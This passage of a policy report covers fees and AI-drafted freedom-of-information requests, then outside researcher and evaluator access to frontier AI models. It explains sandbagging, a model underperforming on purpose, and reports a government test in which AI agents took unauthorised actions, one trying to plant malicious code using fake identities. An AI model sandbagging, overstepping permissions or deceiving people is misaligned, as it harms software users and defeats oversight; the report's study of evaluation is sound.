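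| Type of requester | Change after the fee began | 2013 (fee) | 2016 (no fee) | 2025 (no fee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | −83% | 1,843 | 6,819 | 7,534 |
| Business (with interest groups in 2025) | −53% | 786 | 1,518 | 2,295 |
| Members of parliament | −74% | 54 | 503 | 544 |
| Clients, such as patients and benefit claimants | Included in "others" | 13,822 | 15,551 | 26,094 |
| Others | −44% | 1,911 | 5,237 | 8,873 |
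| All, including staff | Over −50% | 18,985 | 30,417 | 46,277 |

The 83% overstates the fee's effect on journalists, because they sent unusually many requests in early 2003, when the government was proposing to restrict the law. They sent government departments 92 requests a month in 2002, a more normal year, and 28 a month in early 2004, a fall of 70%. Members of parliament were back at about their 2002 level by then.

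The government had also widened the exemptions for cabinet papers and some other records in April 2003, and some reporters may have given up for that reason. The fee's effect is also hard to isolate in the later figures, because the 2014 Act that ended the fee covered more public bodies. But county and city councils were subject to the law throughout, and requests to them for non-personal records rose from 839 in 2013 to 3,293 in 2016. The police, one of the main additions, received only 459 requests in 2016. The press's share of requests also rose around the time the fee ended in October 2014, from 10% in 2013 and 12% in 2014 to 20% in 2015 and 22% in 2016. These shares are well above the 2% to 8% in American counts, although Irish totals also include people's requests for their own files.

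In 2016, journalists made 3.7 times as many requests as in 2013, and companies made 1.9 times as many. The fee therefore seems to have deterred journalists much more than companies.

The fall was large for such a small fee, and its size surprised O'Reilly. At €15 each, the 92 requests a month to government departments would have cost the whole Irish press €1,380 a month. One likely reason is that reporters often ask without knowing whether a record exists, and most such requests lead to no story, while a company usually knows what it wants and what it is worth. Officials told O'Reilly's staff that journalists were sending fewer speculative "trawls". A reporter who expected a refusal also had to consider the other €225 in fees for challenging it. O'Reilly suspected that some people had stopped asking because they thought public bodies would become more secretive, but her staff sampled about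 1,300 files and found no general change in how the bodies treated requests.

Holders of a medical card, which gives people on low incomes free health care, paid €10 instead of €15. The finance minister expected many requesters to qualify, since about a third of the population had a card, but public bodies gave the discount on only 8 of 631 requests in the first six months. O'Reilly thought cardholders might not have heard of the discount.

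The fee did not raise much money either. Public bodies collected about €54,000 in application fees in 2013, less than €3 per request received. But the fee held down the number of requests, and therefore the backlog. Unanswered requests rose from 3,232 at the end of 2013 to 6,018 at the end of 2016, and Peter Tyndall, then the Commissioner, complained that public bodies had not added enough staff. Journalists can now apply for free, but they probably wait longer for an answer.

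Even a very small fee seems to reduce requests. When the Canadian province of Ontario introduced one in 1996, worth about €3 by O'Reilly's conversion, requests fell by more than 20% and took several years to recover.

### Fees that depend on the requester

The American law charges commercial users the most and charges journalists and universities for little besides copying. A requester's category depends largely on what they want the records for, so a company isn't always a commercial requester.

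A fee waiver is a separate matter, and anyone can apply for one. According to the Office of Government Information Services, the requester must show that the records concern identifiable government activities and add something meaningful to what is already public, and must intend to publish them. Agencies generally don't treat newsgathering as a commercial interest, but a reporter still has to make the case for a waiver. An organisation that files often can reuse wording from earlier applications, which gives it another small advantage.

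The fee categories Congress created in 1986 probably haven't changed who asks. Businesses sent about 60% of requests in both the 1978 sample and the 2005 count. This is weak evidence because the two counts cover different agencies, but agencies rarely collect the fees, so they can't deter many companies. Fees could still deter an inexperienced citizen who receives a large estimate and doesn't know that it is negotiable. The Justice Department advises agencies not to use fees to discourage requests, and to help people narrow their requests to reduce the cost.

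### Websites that send the request

Even a free request takes some skill, because the requester has to find the right office, word the question and chase a late reply. WhatDoTheyKnow, a website run by the British charity mySociety, makes this easier. A user picks a public body and types a question, and the site sends the request and publishes it with the answer. MuckRock offers a similar service in the United States.

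WhatDoTheyKnow carries a large share of British requests, including 16.8% of those that UK central government received in 2017 (mySociety, *Understanding FOI in local government*, 2019). Its users made 109,653 requests to public bodies of all kinds in 2022 (mySociety, *Proxy use of WriteToThem*). Councils alone were receiving about 467,000 requests a year (UKAuthority, *FoI requests to councils almost double over decade*), so the site would have sent less than a quarter of council requests even if all of its requests had gone to councils.

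MuckRock is much smaller than WhatDoTheyKnow. It has handled about 120,000 requests since 2010, or about 7,500 a year. That is less than half a percent of what federal agencies alone now receive, and many of MuckRock's requests go to states and cities. Comparing the two sites' shares is a little unfair, because immigration files make up most of the federal total but not of the British one. Even so, WhatDoTheyKnow also handles about fifteen times as many requests, in a country with a fifth of the population.

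The evidence on who uses these sites is thin. For-profit requesters were rare among the MuckRock users in Wagner and Cuillier's survey, so the site seems to serve mostly journalists, academics and citizens, but most of the users they emailed did not complete the survey. For Britain, mySociety's *How many people use Freedom of Information?* (2022) describes citizens asking about matters that affect them and their communities, and argues that debate about the law focuses too much on journalists' troubles with central government. This is mySociety's own description of its users, not a count. The totals also don't show how many of these people would have emailed a request themselves without the site.

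### Requests drafted with AI

A chatbot can suggest making a request to someone who has never heard of the right, whereas a request website is useful only to people who already want to make one. About 12% of people polled by the ICO said they had made a request because a generative AI tool prompted them to, according to *Freedom of Information in the news*, a data journalist's weekly round-up (Miller, 2026). The ICO enforces the UK's freedom-of-information and data protection laws.

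The poll's 12% figure cannot be right for the whole population. That would be more than six million British adults, but councils and government departments together receive something over half a million requests a year. Perhaps the poll covered a narrower group, or people counted any enquiry to a public office as a freedom-of-information request. An ICO director told MPs that he couldn't say definitively that AI was behind the steep rise in complaints to the regulator.

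UK government departments received 46,545 requests in 2025, 21% more than in 2024, with particularly large rises at the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks AI is probably one cause, because when people ask a chatbot about a problem with the state, it may advise them to file a request and offer a draft. This is plausible because those two departments handle immigration and benefits, where many people have such problems. But requests to the Department for Work and Pensions fell slightly in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier (*Freedom of Information statistics January to March 2026 bulletin*). Irish requests grew by 11% in both 2024 and 2025, which is fast but doesn't look like a sudden jump.

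The best direct measurement is American. David Cuillier concluded that at least 29% of the requests sent to the Department of Education in July 2026 were at least partly written by AI, up from almost none before 2025, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). This doesn't mean that AI raised the number of requests by 29%, because some of those people would have written their own. If a share *s* of requests is AI-written and a fraction *f* of those would not otherwise exist, AI has raised the total by

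*s* × *f* / (1 − *s* × *f*)

With *s* at 29%, the rise is 41% if none of the senders would have asked without AI, 17% if half of them would have, and zero if all of them would have. Cuillier's figure, which covers one department in one month, is compatible with any of these.

AI has also made public records more valuable to companies. Starbridge, which has raised $52 million, and Pursuit, which has raised $25.5 million, collect records from thousands of public bodies and use AI to turn them into leads for businesses that sell to governments. According to Newsroom America's summary, Pursuit and an older firm, SmartProcure, each send about 180,000 requests a year, and NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day. If NationGraph does so every working day, it sends about 2.6 million a year, one and a half times as many as the whole federal government receives. SmartProcure used to send Panton,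 a Vermont town of 660 people, about one request a year. It now sends one every quarter, and other companies send them monthly or more often. The town clerk, who also handles the budget and tax disputes, compared answering them to unpaid opposition research.

AI makes it easier for both individuals and companies to request information. Someone in a dispute over benefits may send one request that they would never have sent before, and a data firm can send thousands. Companies' requests can crowd out others in small offices, such as a local office with one clerk, though the reports of rising request numbers do not include waiting times for journalists or residents.

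A flat fee might now deter companies more than Ireland's did. At $15 a request, Pursuit's 180,000 requests would cost $2.7 million a year, over a tenth of the money it has raised. But the fee would presumably also drive away reporters, as Ireland's did, unless they were exempt.

In May 2026 the ICO published guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, which confirms that a request written by AI can still be valid, even if it cites cases that don't exist. Officials may correct mistakes in the request and ask the requester what they want. If a request is too broad to answer within the legal cost limit, officials have to help narrow it. They may consider refusing when somebody uses AI to repeat a request or to disrupt their work. They may also consider refusing when a group uses AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign, which could affect campaigners as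 well as pranksters.

In Ireland, the office that hears appeals over environmental information stopped accepting them by email in April, after receiving long AI-written submissions with errors and irrelevant references. People must now use a web form or the post. According to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), officials worried internally that this could shut out people who are not good with computers, and one admitted that the office had not yet seen many AI-written appeals. The €50 fee already limits automated appeals. The Irish Data Protection Commission also noted a marked increase in people using AI to draft GDPR subject access requests and complaints, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

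Some public bodies hire more people. Chautauqua County in New York State, which blames AI for its rising number of requests, planned to spend $105,982 on another paralegal, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). Some American states have instead passed laws that make it easier to deny requests, and British ministers have discussed lowering the cost limit, according to press reports that Rosenbaum cites. A lower limit would probably harm reporters more than data firms, because a request for years of correspondence takes far longer to answer than one for a standard list of purchases.

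### Publishing without waiting for requests

Miller suggested in December 2026 that publishing more could solve the problem of chatbots telling people to file a request whenever they can't find something. The legal scholars David Pozen and Margaret Kwoka argued for more publication before chatbots were an issue. In the 2017 article where he wrote of corporate capture, Pozen argued that legislators should rely more on duties to publish whole categories of records. Kwoka based her argument on request logs. Companies repeatedly ask for the same kinds of record, such as inspection reports and bid summaries, so an agency can predict what they will want and post it. People's own files can't be posted publicly, but people could receive them without a request. An immigration court could require the government to give a person facing deportation their file, and the EEOC could send a worker the case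 file along with its decision.

If this worked perfectly, most requests would disappear, since companies and people seeking their own files send most of them. Staff would then have more time for requests that nobody can predict, and journalists send a disproportionate share of those.

The main objection is that the holder of the information would choose what to show. Kevin Murphy, Ireland's first Information Commissioner, wrote that the press should not depend only on channels where the provider chooses what to release and when. He thought the Irish law was valuable because it "shifts the initiative to the requester".

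In a 2016 case, for example, Galway's city council told the *Connacht Tribune* how much it had spent in total on hotels and guesthouses for homeless people, but refused to name them or say how much it had paid each one. The Commissioner decided that the public interest required disclosure, because nobody could judge value for money from the total alone. A council that published its spending voluntarily would very likely have published only the total. British figures also suggest that officials left to themselves are too cautious. When requesters to UK central government ask for an internal review, 28% of the reviews at least partly overturn the original refusal. Rosenbaum thinks this is because officials fear trouble for releasing information but get little blame for wrongly withholding it.

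The objection is much weaker against a legal duty to publish a whole category of records. If the FDA had to post every inspection report, neither the agency nor the resellers would choose which ones people see. But somebody has to think of the category first, and requests are a good way to discover it. Irish health boards began to publish nursing home inspection reports automatically after people had used the law to get such material released. It therefore seems best to publish whatever people repeatedly ask for and keep the right to request everything else. Neither Pozen's argument nor Kwoka's requires abolishing requests.

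Informal release has a similar weakness. Ireland's current Commissioner, Ger Deering, wants public bodies to publish more and to answer more questions without a formal process. He welcomed a rise in the share of requests withdrawn or handled outside the Act, from 9% in 2024 to 21% in 2025. But that figure combines people who got an informal answer with people who gave up, and the share of requests granted in full fell from 41% to 34% over the same period. A person who gets an incomplete informal answer may also have to make a formal request before they can appeal.

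### Giving everyone what one person obtained

A more modest rule is to publish whatever a requester obtains, apart from people's own files. WhatDoTheyKnow does this automatically. American agencies have to do it only after three requests for the same record. In 2019, mySociety found that 64% of British councils did not publish a log of their answers. If those councils did, a chatbot could point people to an existing answer instead of drafting a new request.

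When agencies publish the records they release, journalists benefit from other people's requests but may lose the exclusive on their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request takes a reporter five hours and has a one-in-five chance of producing a story, and that an exclusive is worth 40 hours of work to the newspaper. The request is worth eight hours on average, so the reporter sends it. If the agency posts the records the same day and rivals can run the story too, the story might be worth only 20 hours. The request is then worth four hours on average, less than it takes, so the reporter does not send it. Delaying publication by a few weeks would preserve most of the incentive, and the public would lose little.

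At least some requesters want to delay publication of the answers they receive. mySociety's *Public FOI* (2019) describes WhatDoTheyKnow Pro, a separate service that WhatDoTheyKnow built to let users hold back answers for a time. But its existence doesn't show how many requests reporters would drop without it. The ordinary site's popularity shows that many people don't mind immediate publication, though anyone who does can send their request by email instead.

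Resellers would lose more than reporters would if agencies posted the records they release. A reporter adds interviews and explanation to a record, so still has something to sell after the agency posts it. A reseller of contract documents mainly charges for access to them, and would have to compete on searching and sorting instead. Investors who use requests to learn something before the market does would lose their advantage altogether, unless the delay before posting applied to their requests too.

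### What each choice does

Deadlines are harder to assess, because they help only if the body holding the information meets them. In Ireland a missed deadline counts as a refusal, so the requester can go straight to the next stage. Even so, 175 of the 440 cases the Commissioner accepted in 2016 began with a public body missing the first deadline. Reserved places are rarer still. The nearest case is EMA's limit of one request per requester at a time, which reserves nothing for any particular group.

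| Design choice | Whom it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same fee for everyone | Companies over journalists; people seeking their own files, if exempt | Good: Irish figures from before and after both changes, though other rules changed too |
| Higher fees for companies | Journalists and universities, if agencies collect the fees | Weak: American agencies collect very little |
| Eligibility limited to research bodies | Universities and large nonprofits; excludes companies and most journalists | Clear on who is excluded; little on who applies, since few have used the DSA route |
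| Short deadline with a penalty | Journalists, and people facing a hearing or lawsuit | Lacking: reporters say that delay deters them, but there is no before-and-after count |
| Help for applicants | Citizens and first-time requesters; AI tools also help data firms | Good on volume for WhatDoTheyKnow; weak on who the users are and whether they would have asked anyway |
| Reserved places | The chosen group, but only when there are too few places for everyone | Lacking: the effect follows from arithmetic, without a measured case |
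| Release to all | Readers, and people who never ask; works against resellers and possibly reporters seeking exclusives | Lacking: no measurement of how many requests reporters would drop |

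## Outside access to frontier AI models today

No law gives the public a general right to examine a frontier AI model, so outsiders depend mostly on what developers offer. Developers have become fairly generous in letting people use their models, but they give much less access for scrutiny and publish little about who gets it.

### Access for using a model

According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the company began giving 10,000 academics free use of its frontier models in the summer of 2026 and plans to reach 100,000 through 2027. Applicants must work at a selected university or college with high research activity and describe their research and what they want the models for. Each successful applicant can invite four colleagues, who count towards the total, so 2,000 applicants could fill the first 10,000 places. Anthropic's *Expanding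 our support for scientists* (2026) announces a similar scheme, which offers scientists 10,000 one-year subscriptions, free or at $15 a month for heavier use.

A biologist can use one of these subscriptions to analyse gene sequences or draft a grant application. She can also test the model itself, but she sees only what any customer sees.

Even a free subscription can go unused if the university has not approved it. In *After the Award* (2026), Lavinda describes winning a 25-seat research workspace at a university that required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked for permission, received an automated ticket, and had heard nothing more 18 days later. One case can't show how often this happens, but Lavinda also analysed the public terms of ten academic access programmes. Nine stated who could apply, while seven reported nothing about use or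 results. OpenAI or Anthropic runs six of the ten, and neither company reports what recipients in those six did with their access.

Claude Mythos is much harder to get, but Anthropic also offers it mainly for use. The same underlying model is available to everyone as Claude Fable, which has safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to vetted people and organisations.

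In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations an early version of its Mythos model so that they could look for security flaws in important software. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new members, which came from 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

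Governments can also control who gets access. In June the US government blocked Mythos over safety concerns, and two weeks later it let Anthropic supply the model to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a regular application process with three tiers, which opened in October. Individuals, such as independent researchers and people who hunt for software bugs, can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*. The middle tier, Red Team Access, uses "red team" in the cybersecurity sense of attacking an organisation's computers with its permission. The programme is for security work such as authorised break-in tests, not for red-teaming in the AI safety sense, which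 means attacking a model to see whether it can be made to misbehave. Anthropic's ordinary usage policy still applies in full.

A bank that uses Mythos to check its own software learns about that software and only incidentally about Mythos. An examiner might use the same model but would be testing the model itself, often needs to see things that customers cannot, and usually wants to publish the results. *Beyond Release* (2025) similarly notes that deeper technical access helps researchers check a developer's claims and also helps businesses build better-tailored products. A company can therefore grant very deep access without allowing outside scrutiny.

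### What an examiner may need

Later work on access for scrutiny builds on Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They reviewed which forms of access published AI research had relied on, interviewed researchers, and sorted the forms into five kinds:

- *Sampling*: sending prompts automatically and seeing the answers, ideally with the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
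- *Fine-tuning*: training the model further on the researcher's own examples.
- *Inspecting*: looking at the model's internal numbers. These include its *weights*, which it learned in training, and its *activations*, which it computes while working on a particular prompt.
- *Modifying*: changing those numbers and watching what happens.
- *Background information*: the training data, the design, earlier versions, and families of related models that differ in a known way, such as size.

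Some of the researchers interviewed had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable models. Others could describe what a model did but not explain it, because they didn't know how the company had trained it. Sampling was enough for many tests of behaviour in 2023, though researchers doubted it would be enough for later models. Researchers who tried to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings needed the most access, and the interviewees disagreed about how soon such methods would be reliable enough to judge safety.

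Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, access to model families and more information about each model, and would keep old versions available. Researchers can't repeat a test if the company has withdrawn the model.

Output probabilities sound like a technicality, but they can save a tester an enormous amount of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 tries. If a million people ask the question, about 100 of them will get that answer. A tester who can only send queries has a chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries of

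1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's parts. If an answer has five parts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, its probability is one in 10,000. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate this in one pass, while a tester who sees only the model's answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once. The calculation covers only that exact wording, and a model can put the same dangerous advice in many ways, so the result is a lower limit on the risk.

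Ordinary queries also leave a tester unsure why an answer was poor. If a model gives no useful help with making a pathogen, it may not know how, the company may have trained it to refuse, a separate filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A tester can rule out refusal training and filters by using a *helpful-only* version, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, with the filters switched off. The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may show whether it was sandbagging. But the reasoning might not reveal this, so a tester may need to examine the model's activations too.

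Company records contain information that outsiders can't get by testing a model. An outsider might find that a model scores poorly on a dangerous task without knowing that the company's own staff got a much higher score. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one evaluation, OpenAI assured the testing organisation METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance was useful, but METR had to take the company's word for it.

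### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group these forms of access into three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time to work. At level 1 the evaluator can question the model but not see inside it (*black-box* access). Level 2 adds partial access to its workings (*grey-box*), and level 3 gives full access (*white-box*). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but includes different things in each.

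| What the evaluator receives | Level in Charnock and colleagues | Level in Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to ordinary queries | 1 | 1 |
| A helpful-only version | 1 | No separate entry |
| The model's full written reasoning | 1 | 2 |
| The company's standing instructions to the model | 1 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples | 2 | 2 |
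| Activations | 3 for full access | 2 for some, 3 for all |
| The company's own test results | 3 for full reports | 2 |
| Weights | No separate entry | 3 |

If a company announced that it gave evaluators "level 1 access", the public could not tell whether the evaluators had seen the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues wanted a shared vocabulary so that companies, evaluators and governments could compare access arrangements, but these differences show that there isn't one yet.

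Evaluators also get little time. Charnock and colleagues set 20 business days as the minimum even for level 1, but they report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, so a clean result after a week is weak evidence that a model is safe. Longer tests, however, can delay a release, and the company may change the model while the evaluators are still testing an old version.

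As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the company does not release. Researchers have tried it on models with public weights and found harmful behaviour that queries alone had not revealed. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer level 2 without much danger.

Companies have reasons to be careful about outside access. An outsider who can see output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and a leaked list of ways past a safety filter would help attackers. Hurel and colleagues list seven such risks, including stolen models, stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after a test has ended. They recommend ordinary security measures for most of these risks, such as giving each evaluator only the access a test needs and ending it on a fixed date. Charnock and colleagues add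 that evaluators can work through a controlled interface or at the company's offices, so that the weights never leave the company's servers.

Google supported the RUSI project, which consulted staff from AI companies among other experts. The project's paper describes the risks of access in detail but doesn't try to define how much access is enough. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn that careless access could increase risk, while very strict limits could concentrate power and stifle research.

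### Company programmes for researchers

Anthropic's and OpenAI's main programmes for safety researchers offer credit but no extra access. Anthropic usually gives $1,000, which is OpenAI's maximum. Anthropic's programme doesn't cover unreleased models or fine-tuning. OpenAI particularly wants to help early-career researchers and those with little money. According to its FAQ, it checks whether a proposal fits its priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. Neither programme includes any of the features Bucknall and Trager recommended that customers can't already get.

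Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in one week. It reviews them on the first Monday of each month, may reject them for any reason, and does not reply to unsuccessful applicants. An older OpenAI form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, cited a high volume of requests and said the company would contact only those it selected. OpenAI now emails every applicant a decision. Neither company publishes the number of awards, so outsiders can't calculate an approval rate. Some applicants presumably just want free credit, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how many people want to scrutinise Claude.

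OpenAI has come closer to offering researchers access for scrutiny. Its *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test its next frontier models before release. They could build new tests or show, under controlled conditions, how a model might cause serious harm. Applications closed on 10 January 2025, and the announcement gives no number of places. The OpenAI safety fellowship, which provides researchers with a monthly stipend and mentors, explicitly excludes access to internal systems.

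The companies' own descriptions of their schemes give these counts:

| Scheme | Mainly for | Applicants | Places or awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Use | Not given | 10,000 to start, 100,000 planned |
| Claude subscriptions for scientists | Use | Not given | 10,000 on offer |
| Project Glasswing (Claude Mythos) | Use | Not given | About 200 organisations by June 2026 |
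| Anthropic's researcher credits | Safety research on public models | Thousands a month | Not given |
| OpenAI's researcher credits | Safety and social research on public models | "High volume", in an older form | Not given |
| OpenAI's early access for safety testing | Scrutiny | Not given | Not given |

The companies advertise the number of places for people who want to use a model, but do not state the number of awards for researchers who want to study its safety.

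### The evaluators that companies invite

Most scrutiny of unreleased models comes from a small group of *external evaluators*, which test models for companies or governments. Hurel and colleagues name four. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue goals of their own, METR measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, Irregular tests hacking skills, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute works on audits of safety and security.

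The developer chooses which outside testers to invite. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and its page for researchers lists no selection criteria and no way to apply. Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In 2026 METR tested Mythos 5 and judged it probably unable to fully automate AI research projects lasting several weeks, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on the model.

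A company has good reason to prefer evaluators it knows, since they have shown they can keep secrets and run tests quickly. But an evaluator who depends on being invited back has a reason not to annoy the company. *Beyond Release* warns that a company picking researchers by its own priority areas may miss contributions that nobody foresaw.

### Government institutes

The UK institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It had unusually good access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, as of September 2025, Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that customers could not get, and internal security information. The researchers tried to break the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

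This access was voluntary, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests, as Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). About two weeks later, press reports suggested the institute would not get new OpenAI models either, and that Anthropic had held back a second model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. The institute can test a model after release, but that is too late for the company to fix the model's safeguards before anyone uses it.

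Anthropic's reasons are unclear. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but Ticong points out that this had also been true of Mythos 5, which the institute did test. In those tests, the institute gave the models internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic said that its security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations.

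The incident may have made Anthropic more cautious about the institute, but that is a guess. It shows that deep access carries risks, because having fewer safeguards makes a version both more informative to test and more dangerous. It also shows why such tests are worth running, since the institute found the behaviour in conditions that customers never have.

The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which made voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluated models before release. In 2025 the government refocused it on national security, including hidden weaknesses in AI systems made by foreign adversaries.

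### Protection for people who test without an invitation

Anyone can buy access to a public model and test it, but the testing may break the company's rules. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it. Anthropic takes action against an account when the share of its prompts that violate the rules reaches a certain threshold. An ordinary customer sends almost no violating prompts, but if a researcher sends 1,000 prompts designed to get round the safeguards, nearly all of them may count as violations. The company's systems may then be unable to distinguish the researcher from a criminal.

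Researchers may also face lawsuits. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology, lists possible claims for infringing copyright, breaking a contract, and getting round a website's terms or technical controls. Several respondents to the agency's consultation proposed a *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect researchers from liability if they study AI risks responsibly.

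In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to close those people's accounts for doing so. Neither promise would require a company to reveal anything, so the argument about trade secrets is much weaker here than it is against white-box access. The best objection is that criminals would also call themselves researchers. A company could address this by asking testers to register in advance, or by letting a university vouch for them.

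The companies have adopted only parts of this idea. OpenAI lists misuse of its models among the subjects it wants researchers to study, but still requires them to follow its usage policies. A researcher who receives a warning or loses access can appeal through the help centre. Anthropic does not exempt participants in its researcher programme either, but offers two alternatives. People who look for ways round its safeguards can apply to a *bug bounty* programme, which rewards them for what they find. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption for them. The second option is least useful to critics who have no contacts at the company.

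### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and to reduce serious risks to society. Companies can choose to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which commits them to doing this in specific ways.

Measure 3.5 of the code comes closest to a right to ask. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning. They must also publish criteria for assessing applications, and they promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. This is essentially the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted,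 but it covers only evaluators the company accepts.

Other parts of the code cover tests before release. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should also receive, where relevant, information such as the company's standing instructions to the model, its training data and its past test results. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies should probably also provide the version with the fewest safeguards for tests before release, since the security risks and costs are similar before and after release. That is a reasonable inference, but a company could reply that the code says this only about models already on the market.

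The code's central word is "appropriate", which it doesn't define precisely. A company can meet the standard by following "best practice", meaning what developers already generally accept. Companies therefore help set the standard by which the regulator will judge them, and if they all gave evaluators very little, that could start to look like best practice. The 20-day figure is valuable because outsiders can check it.

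Under Measure 3.5 of the code, the company still judges how many evaluators are adequate and who qualifies, whereas under the DSA a regulator decides. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions the code on its page for outside researchers, so somebody who starts there would not learn about this route.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, including risks to mental health.

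ChatGPT's DSA designation will also let vetted researchers request OpenAI's non-public data, for example to study how ChatGPT chooses and ranks the news sites it cites. OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator would presumably decide on these requests. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) compares this kind of request with AlgorithmWatch's pending one about Google's AI Overviews.

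The DSA's other route, which gives access to data already public on a service, may be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most of ChatGPT's answers are visible only to the person who asked.

It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but people often chat with it without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not seem to separate the two functions, and that the Commission treated Snapchat similarly, designating it for its social network but not its private messages. They also see an argument for a wider reading, because the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which may include both the chat function and the underlying model.

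Researchers studying whether ChatGPT's search results favour certain publishers have a right to data under either reading of the designation, but those studying whether long conversations with it harm people's mental health may have one only under the wider reading. The courts might have to settle which reading is correct, and OpenAI has an interest in the narrower one. Under both, the designation covers ChatGPT and gives researchers no right to data about Claude.

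### Records that regulators hold

AI companies do not have to answer freedom-of-information requests, but regulators usually do, and they hold some records about the companies. In September 2025 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, received two requests from journalists about a meeting with OpenAI that April. One asked for the minutes and briefing notes, and the other for all records of the meeting, including letters and presentations. The regulator granted both in part on 14 October, five to six weeks after receiving them, according to its *FOI Disclosure Log Q3 2025*.

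According to the log, both requests cited Ireland's public register of lobbying, where OpenAI's meeting appeared. Without the register, the journalists might never have known about the meeting. The log does not show what the regulator released or withheld in response. At least a dozen other requests from journalists appear in the log for that quarter, including one for senior officials' correspondence with X, Google, Facebook and TikTok.

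Requests like these can show what a company told a regulator and what the regulator thought of it. They cannot force the company to create a record or to let anyone test a model. If a developer gave a regulator its internal test results, a requester could in principle obtain the regulator's copy, but freedom-of-information laws commonly let officials withhold trade secrets. Reporters are therefore more likely to obtain the minutes of a meeting about a model than data on its performance.

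## Would access to frontier models be captured or go unused?

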